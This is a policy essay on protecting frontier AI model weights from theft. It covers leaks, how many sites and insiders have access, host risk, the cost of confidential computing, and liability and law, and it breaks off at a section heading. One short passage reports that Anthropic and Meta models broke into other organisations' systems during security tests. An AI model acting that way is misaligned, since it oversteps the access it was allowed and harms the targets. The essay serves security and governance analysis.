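The kind of attack determines which column applies. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic sorts the threats to its weights into six categories: compromised staff devices, supply-chain attacks, physical attacks, compromised cloud infrastructure, privilege escalation (gaining more permissions than an account should have) and data exfiltration (getting the files out).

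Only physical attacks clearly fit the first column. A thief who bribes a technician in Indiana gains no access to the machines in Texas. Someone who takes over the laptop of an engineer with access to every site can steal the weights no matter how many sites there are, and a malicious software update could reach all of them at once. Attacks on cloud infrastructure fall in between, since a thief who took over Amazon's internal systems might reach every Amazon site but none of Google's. Exfiltration is the last step in most of these attacks, so it follows the pattern of whichever attack let the thief in.

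A developer that closed 15 of its 20 sites but left the same engineers with access to the weights would reduce its physical risk far more than its other risks. To reduce the others, it would have to give fewer people access, limit what each account can do and check its software more carefully.

One outside supplier can also create a flaw shared by several developers whose defences are otherwise separate. In 2026 Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. The Next Web reported that both companies had used the same testing firm, Irregular, which blamed a misconfigured test environment. These incidents illustrate the shared risk, though they were not thefts of weights.

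Using different equipment at each site would not help much, because a thief needs to breach only one site and could look for flaws in more kinds of equipment.

### Two leaks of copies that developers had handed out

Both known leaks of leading models fit the case of a poorly secured site. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta has not publicly named the leaker, but the copy almost certainly came from someone it had approved, because those people had full copies on machines that Meta did not control.

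The source of the Mistral leak is clearer. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then said publicly that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it, and that it was a compressed and watermarked version of an old model. The watermark, a hidden mark in the files, may have helped Mistral recognise its model but could not stop anyone from downloading it.

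In both cases the developer had given complete copies to outsiders, and it probably took only one of them to share the files. By the formula, if a developer gave the weights to 1,000 people and each had a 1 in 200 chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be over 99 percent.

The leaks are strong evidence against giving customers files they can freely copy, but much weaker evidence about the risk of adding a guarded data centre, where customers can only query the model. They also don't show how well a sealed server, such as the ones Google supplies for Gemini, would resist a dishonest customer.

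### What the lack of known thefts shows

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no publicly confirmed theft of closed weights as of December 2025. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks are consistent with this finding because the developers had chosen to share those weights with outsiders.

No confirmed case seems to have emerged in 2026 either. The nearest was in April, when contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software query a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they could use Claude Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks, but nobody took its weights. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, which it could not have done if they had copied the weights.

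Chinese developers can also benefit from American models without stealing the weights, by training their own models on the American models' answers. This is called extraction, or distillation. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of Chinese developers' apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Reducing the number of sites does not prevent extraction, because it only requires querying the model.

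The clean record is reassuring only to the extent that thefts become public. If developers had between them run 50 sites for three years, with a 2 percent risk of theft at each site every year, the chance of no thefts would be about 5 percent. If every theft became public, a clean record would therefore suggest that the real risk was lower. But if victims noticed and disclosed only a quarter of thefts, the chance of hearing about none would be 47 percent. The record is therefore weak evidence against thefts by states, which have strong reasons to hide them.

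Thieves already use many of the methods they would need to steal model weights. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an early version of the RAND study as finding evidence that attackers "actively" used the routes it listed. That evidence came from attacks on many kinds of target, so it doesn't show how often the methods would work against a frontier developer.

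In April 2025 TIME reported on a study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. Gladstone said it had learned, while speaking with national security officials and data-centre operators, that someone had attacked a leading American technology company's AI data centre and stolen intellectual property. The claim remains unverified, and Gladstone did not name the company or say that the stolen material included weights. Even if the account is accurate, it does not show whether the thief used a weakness specific to that building or one that other sites shared.

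The same study cites a former OpenAI researcher who described two flaws that would let attackers steal weights. One had reportedly gone unfixed for months after someone raised it on the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI told TIME that the claims appeared outdated and did not reflect its current practices.

### How secure the leading developers are

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

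Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told Gupta that the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (*OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). Anthropic responded that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem required cooperation between companies and governments. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI, according to the Greek news site Newsit.

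Anthropic's February risk report says that the protections for its more capable models are meant to stop most non-state attackers, but not states with advanced methods or "sophisticated insiders". The report counts anyone who has continuous access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, as a sophisticated insider. The protections are therefore not designed to stop people with such access, which strengthens the case for keeping the access list short.

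If the assessments are right, closing sites would do more to protect a developer from criminals than from the most capable states. Suppose a state that makes a serious effort has a 60 percent chance of stealing the weights at each site. It would almost certainly succeed if there were five sites, and closing four of them would still leave it a 60 percent chance. To make that risk small, the developer would also need much better protection at the remaining site.

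OpenAI and Anthropic have both introduced controls that apply across sites. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reported that OpenAI had begun keeping internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection, and limiting staff to projects they had clearance for. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to weights, and blocks staff from saving them to cloud storage outside its protected area. Blocking these saves should make forgotten copies rarer, but Anthropic does not say how many it has found.

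According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic also expects weight security to become harder, partly because it keeps adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies. Expanding this way can place weights at a poorly secured site. The post adds that stealing weights becomes more attractive as developers block distillation and check customers more closely, so the clean record may not last.

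It also reports that Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the public, has the same weights as Mythos 5, which is available only by invitation. A site that serves only Fable 5 therefore needs as much protection as one that serves Mythos 5.

### The risk that comes with each host

A developer that rents sites from several cloud companies also has to trust each of them. Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that a developer's weights can be no safer than its hosts' data centres. If an executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft ordered a theft, he writes, the company's staff would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could alter the access logs.

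Habryka estimated a roughly 6 percent chance that at least one of the three companies would consider such an attempt worth the risk within a year. If the companies are independent and equally likely to try, that is about 2 percent each. This is one critic's guess, and it covers attempts, not successes. But if he is right that the danger comes from the companies themselves, removing the weights from half of Amazon's sites would hardly reduce it, while removing them from all of Amazon's sites would reduce it by about a third.

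The strongest objection seems to be that a host would have far too much to lose by stealing the weights. In an exchange that Habryka reproduces, the technology entrepreneur Max Hodak argues that the theft would almost certainly be a serious crime and that Microsoft would lose much more if caught than it could gain. Habryka answers that Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests despite similar dangers. The comparison shows that large companies sometimes take such risks but gives little idea of how often.

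Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applies the same protections in every cloud that runs its models. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said that its policy did not cover the kind of theft Habryka described. Both answers can be true, because Anthropic could hold every host to the same standard and that standard could still be too low to stop a host's own executives.

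They also disagreed about how many people at the hosts could steal the weights. Habryka thought Anthropic's broad definition of a sophisticated insider would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 he had expected. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the hosts had authorised access to weights, and guessed that others who could log in to the machines would find it difficult to take the weights.

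The difference matters because the formula also applies to people. If each of 100 people had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping a thief succeed, the total annual risk would be 9.5 percent, and with 2,500 people it would be 92 percent. The larger figure exaggerates the risk, because most people who can reach a machine are probably much less useful to a thief than someone with permission to read the files. Confidential computing would reduce the risk further, but only once chips can resist attacks by people with physical access.

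### Buildings shared with other tenants

Some data centres rent space to several companies, an arrangement called colocation. Each tenant has its own racks but shares the building's power, cooling and network connections. A spy could get in by posing as one of the contractors who replace equipment, or by working for another tenant, and might then plant a listening device near the developer's machines or swap a part for one that leaks data.

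This danger raises the risk at each shared building separately, because a spy in one gets no closer to the others. Suppose sharing doubles the risk at a site from 2 to 4 percent. A developer with five shared sites would face an 18.5 percent risk of theft from at least one of them. Closing one site would reduce that risk to 15 percent, and moving all five into unshared buildings would reduce it to 9.6 percent. Putting all the weights into one large building would help less if it still had other tenants.

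Cloud companies often run several customers' programs on one computer and rely on software to keep them apart. A flaw in that software could let one customer read another's data, and it would probably exist everywhere the cloud company uses the same software, so closing sites would not help much. The developer would need machines that serve no other customers, which RAND already requires at SL3.

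There is no publicly confirmed case of theft of frontier weights through a neighbouring tenant. It is also unclear how many sites holding such weights have other tenants, since a cloud company may occupy a whole building. The danger of sharing a site is a good reason to ask about other tenants before choosing one, and to wall off the machines if the site is shared. It is a weaker reason for a general limit on the number of sites, because a developer could have many sites without sharing any.

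### What would settle how much closing sites helps

The most useful information would be a record of serious break-in attempts, sorted by method. Closing sites would remove much of the risk if most attempts relied on something specific to one building, but if most relied on staff accounts or common software, the developer would do better to focus on securing those. The record would also need to show how many sites the developer had each year, so that the rate of attempts per site could be calculated.

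Some of this data may come from Congress. In letters dated 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights. Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, reports that he also asked about their defences against such theft. The companies did not immediately respond to her requests for comment. If they give Khanna only a total number of attempts, it will not show whether more sites led to more attempts.

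Developers could also hire a team to try to steal a fake set of weights from each of their sites. If the team got into several sites in the same way, the risk would be mostly shared. Such tests are much better at finding weaknesses than at measuring p. Failure at all ten sites would not prove that the sites were safe, because a team with a 26 percent chance of success at each site would still fail at all ten about one time in 20.

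A different watermark in each site's copy would show which site the weights came from if they later appeared online. This would not help if a thief kept the copy private, and further training might erase the watermark.

Developers have good reason not to publish the locations of their sites or the weaknesses that testers found. They could give these details confidentially to a government agency or an auditor, who could combine figures from several companies and publish the rate of successful break-ins per site and per host.

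## What strong weight security costs

Closing a site saves a developer only the security costs that repeat at each site. Developers publish very little about their security budgets, and most of the available figures come from benchmarks, trade bodies and policy proposals.

### Security staff

A central security team costs about the same however many sites the developer has. The team reviews code, investigates alarms and writes the software that controls access. If a developer with 5,000 staff assigned 5 percent of them to security, the team would have 250 people and cost $100 million a year, assuming $400,000 each for pay, benefits and equipment. The extra cost would be lower, since any large developer already employs some of these people.

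Other staff have to work in a particular building. Under the draft SL5 standard, each guarded zone needs about eight full-time staff, who would cost about $3.4 million a year at the same rate. Thiergart and colleagues would also require a cleared escort for anyone without the highest clearance, including suppliers' technicians. If 20 of these technicians were at work at any hour, the developer would need another 84 full-time escorts, costing about $34 million a year. The number of escorts depends mostly on how many machines need repair, so dividing the same chips among several sites would not change it much.

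Finding these people may be harder than paying them. Vetting for the top clearances includes interviews with candidates and their references. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether a private company can vet people well enough without the government's help.

### Buildings

The draft bases its building rules on ICD 705, the US standard for classified rooms. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier with soundproofing and, where possible, no windows. Shielding blocks the radio signals that machines give off, which could reveal secrets to someone listening outside. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors, and guards must respond to an alarm within five or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store the protected material. A developer that wants only to prevent theft of weights and keys could apply fewer of these rules than one that also fears sabotage or theft of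 research know-how.

There seems to be no public estimate of how much these rules would add to the price of a large AI site. Ordinary data centres spend 5 percent or less of their building budget on physical security, and sometimes less than 1 percent when major companies build at scale, according to *Securing Data Centers* (Dunton, 2025), a paper for the Security Industry Association. The association represents companies that sell security equipment, so it has an interest in making these budgets look too small. If the 5 percent figure is right, a developer that added 10 percent to its building budget for security would spend at least three times the usual amount.

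The cost also depends on what the 10 percent applies to. The property company JLL, quoted in *Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost*, forecast that the building and basic infrastructure would cost $11.3 million per megawatt in 2026, and that fitting them out for AI could add as much as $25 million. For a 1-gigawatt site with a total price of $50 billion, 10 percent is $1.1 billion if it applies only to the building and basic infrastructure, or $5 billion if it applies to everything. The true figure may lie in between, since the draft requires shielded cabinets for some of the machines as well as shielded rooms.

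In the best-known cost estimate for SL5, Nevo writes that building full-scale SL5 facilities would take "tens of billions" of dollars. His proposal does not break down the figure or specify how many facilities it covers or whether it includes the chips. An ordinary AI site can cost that much, so the estimate does not isolate the extra cost of security.

Most of the building cost depends on how much the developer builds rather than on the number of sites. Ten shielded halls need about ten times as much shielding as one, whether they stand together or in ten different states. But each site needs its own fences, guard posts and team to answer alarms.

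### Hardware and lost computing efficiency

Encryption equipment is one of the few costs that can grow faster than the number of sites. With two encryption devices at each end of every link, as in the draft, two sites need one link and four devices. Five sites need ten links and 40 devices if each connects directly to every other, but only four links and 16 devices if four of them connect to a central fifth.

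Chips are a much larger expense. No manufacturer yet sells one that meets the draft's requirements, so there is no price to compare, but researchers have measured how much confidential computing slows today's chips. This slowdown adds to a developer's costs for every protected chip, wherever the chip is.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same work with confidential mode on and off on one machine with eight B200 chips. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which appears to have a commercial interest in the technology. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tests two small models on one older chip. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same type of chip but repeatedly swaps models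 in and out of its memory. The table converts their results to output lost compared with the same work in ordinary mode.

| Work | Chips | Output lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering users, software adjusted for confidential mode | Four or eight B200s | 1.5 to 3 percent | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering users, standard software | One B200 | 34 to 39 percent | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training | Eight B200s | 10 to 12 percent, or 19 percent with a more compact number format | Asad and Grunseid |
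| Answering users at a fixed rate of requests | One H100 | 15 to 17 percent | Wang and colleagues |
| Answering users while swapping models | One H100 | 31 to 41 percent | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |

Confidential mode barely slows the calculations inside a chip. The delays come from encrypting the instructions sent by the ordinary processor and the data that chips send one another. With standard software, the B200 had to wait for the processor after every step. Asad and Grunseid removed nearly all of that delay by changing the software, so a developer with good engineers should not have to accept a loss of a third.

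Researchers could not eliminate the performance loss from encrypting traffic between chips. The loss is small when a model writes long answers, but they measured about 14 percent with answers of only 256 tokens. The loss is larger in training because the chips exchange data constantly.

Loading a model also takes longer in confidential mode. Data reached a chip at 3.5 gigabytes a second, compared with 51.6 in ordinary mode. At those speeds, loading one chip's 125-gigabyte share of the example model would take 36 seconds instead of 2.4. The delay hardly matters if the model then runs for days, but it helps explain the heavy losses when researchers kept swapping models.

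None of these tests resembles a frontier training run, which uses tens of thousands of chips in many machines. Confidential mode on the B200 blocks the direct route that chips in different machines normally use to exchange data and sends the traffic through the ordinary processors instead. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect of this rerouting, so the loss in large-scale training on B200s could be well above 12 percent.

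Even a small loss of output is expensive because, as IFP's *Special Compute Zones* points out, AI chips cost far more than the electricity to run them and are in short supply. A developer that loses 5 percent of its output has to buy about 5 percent more chips to compensate, if it can get them. Wang and colleagues suggest that anyone planning a service like theirs start by reserving 15 to 25 percent extra capacity.

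### Slower research and delayed sales

Nobody seems to have measured how much strict weight security slows research. The draft SL5 standard would add at least two delays. Code for the weight enclaves would need approval, and all data from outside, including training text, images and software, would wait in a separate holding area while a program checked it for hidden attacks and people reviewed whatever the program flagged. Thiergart and colleagues admit that reliable detection is an unsolved problem. A cautious program would flag a lot of harmless data, and researchers would wait longer for it.

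These delays depend on how staff work, so closing sites would not shorten them much. It could lengthen them if the remaining sites had too few chips and teams had to queue.

Strengthening security can delay work on a model, as it did at OpenAI in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. It paused internal Astra work that did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI started that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing Astra on 3 September.

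OpenAI has not published what the pause cost. A developer that spends $20 billion a year on computing spends about $770 million every two weeks. If a two-week pause left a tenth of its chips idle, it would lose about $77 million. The developer could reduce that loss by using the chips to serve customers, but the new model would still go on sale later than planned.

OpenAI wanted the August pause to tighten control over what its models might do during training and testing, as well as to guard against theft. eWeek describes automated systems that monitor a model's reasoning and use of tools. Those systems need computing power of their own. The case shows that a leading developer will accept a delay of a few weeks for stronger controls, but it gives little evidence about whether the developer would accept a year.

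A year's delay to a new site could cost as much as the building work. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, estimates that opening a year late would cost a typical 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. If the loss grows in proportion to size, a 1-gigawatt site would lose more than $5 billion. Carnegie studied delays in getting permits and electricity, but a site that opened late because of its shielding would lose income in the same way.

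### A worked budget

Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff and one $50 billion site, and spends $20 billion a year on computing, including the site's chips and power. It employs the 250 security staff, pays a 10 percent premium on the entire site, and loses 5 percent of its computing to confidential mode. Both percentages are assumptions. The table adds up these costs over five years, ignoring inflation and interest.

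| Cost over five years | One $50 billion site | The same $50 billion split among three sites | Three $50 billion sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 security staff | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 10 percent building premium | $5 billion | $5 billion | $15 billion |
| 5 percent efficiency loss | $5 billion | $5 billion | $15 billion |
| Total | $10.5 billion | $10.5 billion | $30.5 billion |

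The last column assumes that computing costs triple along with the number of sites.

The 250 staff are by far the cheapest item. The efficiency loss costs $1 billion a year, ten times as much as the staff, and the building premium for one site equals 50 years of their pay. Reducing the loss from 5 percent to 3 would save $400 million a year, so hiring more engineers to do this could easily pay for itself.

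Splitting the same computing among three sites barely changes the total cost. Even if each of the two additional sites needed $100 million of its own fences, guard posts and alarms, the total would rise only to $10.7 billion. Merging small sites into one large site may reduce the risk of theft, but it probably wouldn't save a developer much money.

Limiting copies saves much more if the developer protects only some of its computing. Suppose it has three $50 billion sites but keeps its most sensitive model at only one. It would avoid $10 billion in building premiums and $10 billion in lost efficiency over five years, but it could not run that model at the other two sites. Protecting all three would be the better choice only if running the model at those two sites earned more than $4 billion a year in extra profit.

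These estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. The building premium for one site falls from $5 billion to $1.1 billion if it applies only to the building and its basic infrastructure. An efficiency loss of 1 to 12 percent would cost $1 billion to $12 billion over five years. The budget leaves out slower research and lost sales, either of which could cost more than everything in the table.

These sums are small for the industry. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026. The one-site total averages $2.1 billion a year, or 0.3 percent of that investment, and the total for three large sites averages 0.8 percent. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* cites analysts who expect such spending to pass $1 trillion by 2027.

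But security would cost the developer in the example the equivalent of more than 10 percent of its own computing bill. Nevo argues that a company that invests heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage if its competitors do not. Those competitors could spend the same $2.1 billion on chips.

### Whether existing sites can be upgraded

If developers could add strong security later, they could put off most of these costs until a model clearly needed it. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI told TIME that adding it later might be impossible, and that dozens of data centres could become "stranded assets that can't be retrofitted for the level of security that's required".

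Other sources make weaker claims. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on interviews and input from 21 experts, concludes that building security in from the start is simpler, cheaper and "sometimes necessary". Thiergart and colleagues write that the capabilities with long lead times "cannot be retrofitted on short notice", which leaves open whether a developer could add them with several years to prepare. Nevo wants the government to study which existing government and commercial sites it could upgrade, so he evidently considers the question open.

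The answer probably differs for each part of a site. A developer can change its software, access lists and staff without altering the building. RAND designed its SL3 controls to be introduced within six to 12 months, which suggests that most existing sites could reach that level. Chips wear out or become outdated within a few years, so their replacements can have better protection if manufacturers have designed it by then.

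Shielding and hidden tampering are harder to address. Under the draft, builders should include shielding against leaking signals in the original construction as far as practicable. Adding it later could mean emptying a hall and rebuilding its walls, power supply and cooling connections. If an attacker altered cables or power equipment before installation, the developer would have to inspect or replace parts throughout the building.

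Armag's *How to “SCIF” a Modular Data Center* explains that a commercial modular data centre, a small one that arrives in prefabricated sections, can be converted to meet the ICD 705 standard, though the work affects nearly every part of the structure. Armag has a commercial reason to be optimistic, and a prefabricated unit is much simpler than a gigawatt campus.

However, a developer may not need to convert a whole campus. If the final standard allows a weight enclave to be a single room, the developer could rebuild one hall and keep the most sensitive weights there. Carnegie's estimate suggests that closing a 100-megawatt hall for a year would cost roughly $500 million, though that estimate is for a new site opening late. Harris's warning is therefore much more convincing for a developer that wants SL5 across an entire existing site than for one that needs only SL3 or a single protected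 hall.

To have the option of SL5, a developer would have to pay for shielded halls and suitable chips years before it knew whether it needed them. In May 2025 Thiergart described the task force's goal as giving American developers that option within three years, and the March 2026 draft gives a target of 2028 or 2029. The task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is feasible only if the halls and chips already exist. A developer that waited could have its software protections ready but no shielded building to run the software in.

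RAND's purpose-built centres for running finished models might be ready sooner because they use existing technology, but RAND has not published a price or a construction schedule. Dunton's account of ordinary data centres suggests that even a good plan can go wrong during construction, because companies cut security late to save money, then pay to add it back after the building opens.

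## The case for making developers and their partners pay

A developer decides how many copies of its weights exist and where they go, and it keeps the income from selling the model. Some people argue that it should therefore pay to protect those copies, and pay for the harm if someone steals one. A developer that had to pay these costs would think harder before opening another site. Hosting partners also earn money from holding the weights, so the same argument applies to them.

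The argument depends mostly on who pays for the harm. Developers already pay for their own security and choose how much to buy, so a rule that only made them pay for the level they chose would change very little.

### What a theft costs the developer and everyone else

Suppose a theft of weights would cost the developer $5 billion in lost business, and everyone together, including the developer, $55 billion. The developer could take a security measure that costs $1 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft by 5 percentage points. The measure is worth $250 million a year to the developer, so taking it would leave the company $750 million a year worse off. But it is worth $2.75 billion a year to everyone together, far more than it costs.

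A developer acting only in its own interest would buy the measure if it cut the chance of theft by at least 20 percentage points. A cut of just under 2 points would be enough to justify the measure for society as a whole, including the developer. Many worthwhile measures could fall between those two figures.

The gap is widest for costs that recur every year. If the $1 billion were a single payment for something that lasted five years, the developer would get $1.25 billion of value from it and have good reason to pay. The efficiency loss from confidential computing, $1 billion a year in the earlier budget, is harder to justify to shareholders.

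All these figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. If a theft would cost the developer $20 billion, perhaps because governments and large customers would leave, self-interest alone would justify this measure. Nevo thinks companies currently feel only a fraction of the potential harm. His example is a foreign state that hides a flaw in an AI system to exploit in a war. The flaw would not affect the company's profits in peacetime. This example is about tampering, but a state that stole weights and used them quietly might also do the developer little visible damage.

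The same reasoning applies to the number of sites. Suppose a sixth site would earn the developer an extra $200 million a year but raise the yearly chance of theft by 1 percentage point. The developer would open the site because the added risk costs it only $50 million a year, although the total cost to everyone is $550 million. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would open the site only if it could keep the added risk below about 0.36 points, perhaps with better guards. Making developers pay would therefore lead to fewer sites in some cases and better-protected sites in others.

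### Legal duties, liability and insurance

A government could make developers take account of the wider harm in at least three ways. It could require particular security measures, make developers pay for damage after a theft, or require them to carry insurance.

Legal duties take effect before anything goes wrong, and enforcing them doesn't require tracing a later attack back to a stolen model. But officials have to know which measures to require, and even specialists disagree about what SL4 and SL5 need. The penalty also has to be large enough to change the developer's decision. The developer in the example saves $750 million a year by leaving out the measure, so if regulators caught half of such violations, the fine would have to exceed $1.5 billion. An order to stop using a model could work better, because it threatens the developer's income directly.

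Liability lets the developer, which knows its own systems best, choose which measures to take. It would be useful even if it didn't cover all the harm. The developer would buy the measure if it expected a theft to cost it $20 billion, with $5 billion in its own losses and $15 billion in damages, which is 30 percent of the harm to others.

Even 30 percent may be too high. The developer might never notice the theft, and a state would try to hide its use of the model. Victims would have to show that the attacker used the stolen weights rather than a model anyone can download. A company also cannot pay more than it has. If the business were worth $10 billion, the measure would be worth at most $500 million a year to its owners, however large the damages. Liability is therefore a weak incentive for a small developer with a dangerous model.

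Insurance could help with that last problem, because the insurer would have the money to pay. It could also reward careful developers each year with lower premiums. If a measure cut the chance of theft from 10 percent to 5, a fair premium for $50 billion of cover would fall from $5 billion to $2.5 billion, before the insurer's own costs. An insurer would therefore have a strong reason to ask how many sites a developer has and who can enter them.

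But a developer has no reason to insure against harm it would never have to pay for, so developers would buy insurance only if they were liable for the harm or the law required them to have cover. Insurers would also struggle to set a price, since developers do not publish how often they face serious break-in attempts. Insurers probably would not offer $50 billion of cover for one company, and a policy that excluded attacks by states would leave out the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

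For now, legal duties look the most practical of the three. They can work without a record of past thefts, and an inspector can check that a developer has an inventory of its copies. Liability could add pressure where someone can trace the harm. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) reviewed seven American security regimes in other sectors and found that the bodies behind them had judged market forces insufficient.

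### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models has the most detailed rules. The code is voluntary and gives developers a way to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its security provisions appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies only to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

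A developer that signs the code must keep a secure register of all devices and locations where it stores the weights of models it has not published. In the earlier example of 97 complete sets, the register would have to include the old checkpoints and the forgotten copy on the research server. On a plain reading, it would also have to include copies at Amazon or Microsoft. It would not have to include the thousands of copies loaded into the chips' memory.

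The code also requires alerts when someone copies weights to a device the developer does not manage, and restrictions on who may enter the data centres. Developers must limit the number of people who can reach the weights without going through a restricted interface, and check every six months who still needs access. They must use confidential computing "as appropriate". The code does not set a maximum number of copies, sites or people with access.

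Signatories can replace a measure on this list with another that achieves the same objective, and can introduce measures in stages as their models become more capable. Each developer chooses which attackers it aims to stop, but these must include insiders and non-state outside attackers, which is close to SL3. The developer must explain its choices in a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, and say how far its security follows recognised guidance. The code gives RAND's 2024 study as an example of such guidance.

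California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is much less specific. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfer.

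The law does not define "unreleased". The word most naturally describes weights that the developer has not published, including those of a model on sale through a cloud service. If a court took it to mean only models that are not yet on sale, the duty would not cover most copies at hosting partners.

Several other features of SB 53 limit its effect on weight security:

- The company writes its own framework. It may also weaken it later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
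- It may leave out details to protect its security, so the public may never learn how many sites it has.
- The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, a tiny fraction of the $750 million that the developer in the example saves each year.
- A theft of weights counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" in its own right only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovered a theft before anyone got hurt might therefore not have to report it.

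The last of these seems the most serious gap. The state could help measure the risk of theft by collecting reports from every developer, but under this definition it may hear only about thefts that have already led to a disaster. SB 53 does protect employees responsible for managing such risks if they report that their company is breaking the law, so officials may learn of poor security from them.

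New York's RAISE Act similarly requires a framework that covers cybersecurity practices for unreleased weights, according to The Computer & Internet Lawyer (2026). The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* advises developers to prepare a framework and review it at least once a year.

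New York will make large developers pay, but only for the state's oversight, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They must also report incidents within 72 hours. The final law dropped a requirement for outside audits, so the state will have less independent evidence of whether a developer's security matches its description.

The table compares the EU code and SB 53 with the measures RAND proposed for SL3, which nobody is legally bound to follow.

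| | EU code | SB 53 | RAND's SL3 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | Register of all stored copies, no maximum | Not mentioned | Several people approve each new full copy |
| Sites | Restricted entry and inspections, no maximum | Not mentioned | "A small number" of central locations |
| People with access | Limited, but no figure | No limit | 100, 50 or 20, depending on the kind of access |
| Hosting partners | No separate duties | No duties for others' models | Security must match the developer's |

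Amazon, Google and Microsoft also train their own models, so SB 53 may apply to them as developers. Even then, their frameworks need to cover only those models, not the ones they host for others.

The state laws may not survive in their present form. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that go beyond a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) suggests that the California and New York laws could be prime targets. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for a federal law that lets agencies set minimum safety standards and hold companies to them. Such a standard could require an inventory of copies or set a rule for hosts, which SB 53 leaves to the developer.

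### What developers have promised

Developers' own commitments matter because SB 53 allows a large developer to be penalized for breaking its published framework. In 2025 those commitments were modest. Nevo noted that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 is not designed to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have strengthened their plans since.

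Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, it rewrote its safety policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change is good evidence that competition can weaken a voluntary promise, even at a company that had made safety part of its public identity.

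On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. An outside auditor could help secure weights, for example by comparing a developer's inventory with what is on its servers. But Amazon and Microsoft, which host other companies' weights, did not sign, and an auditor working for a developer would still need the host's permission to inspect its buildings.

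### How developers and hosts divide the work

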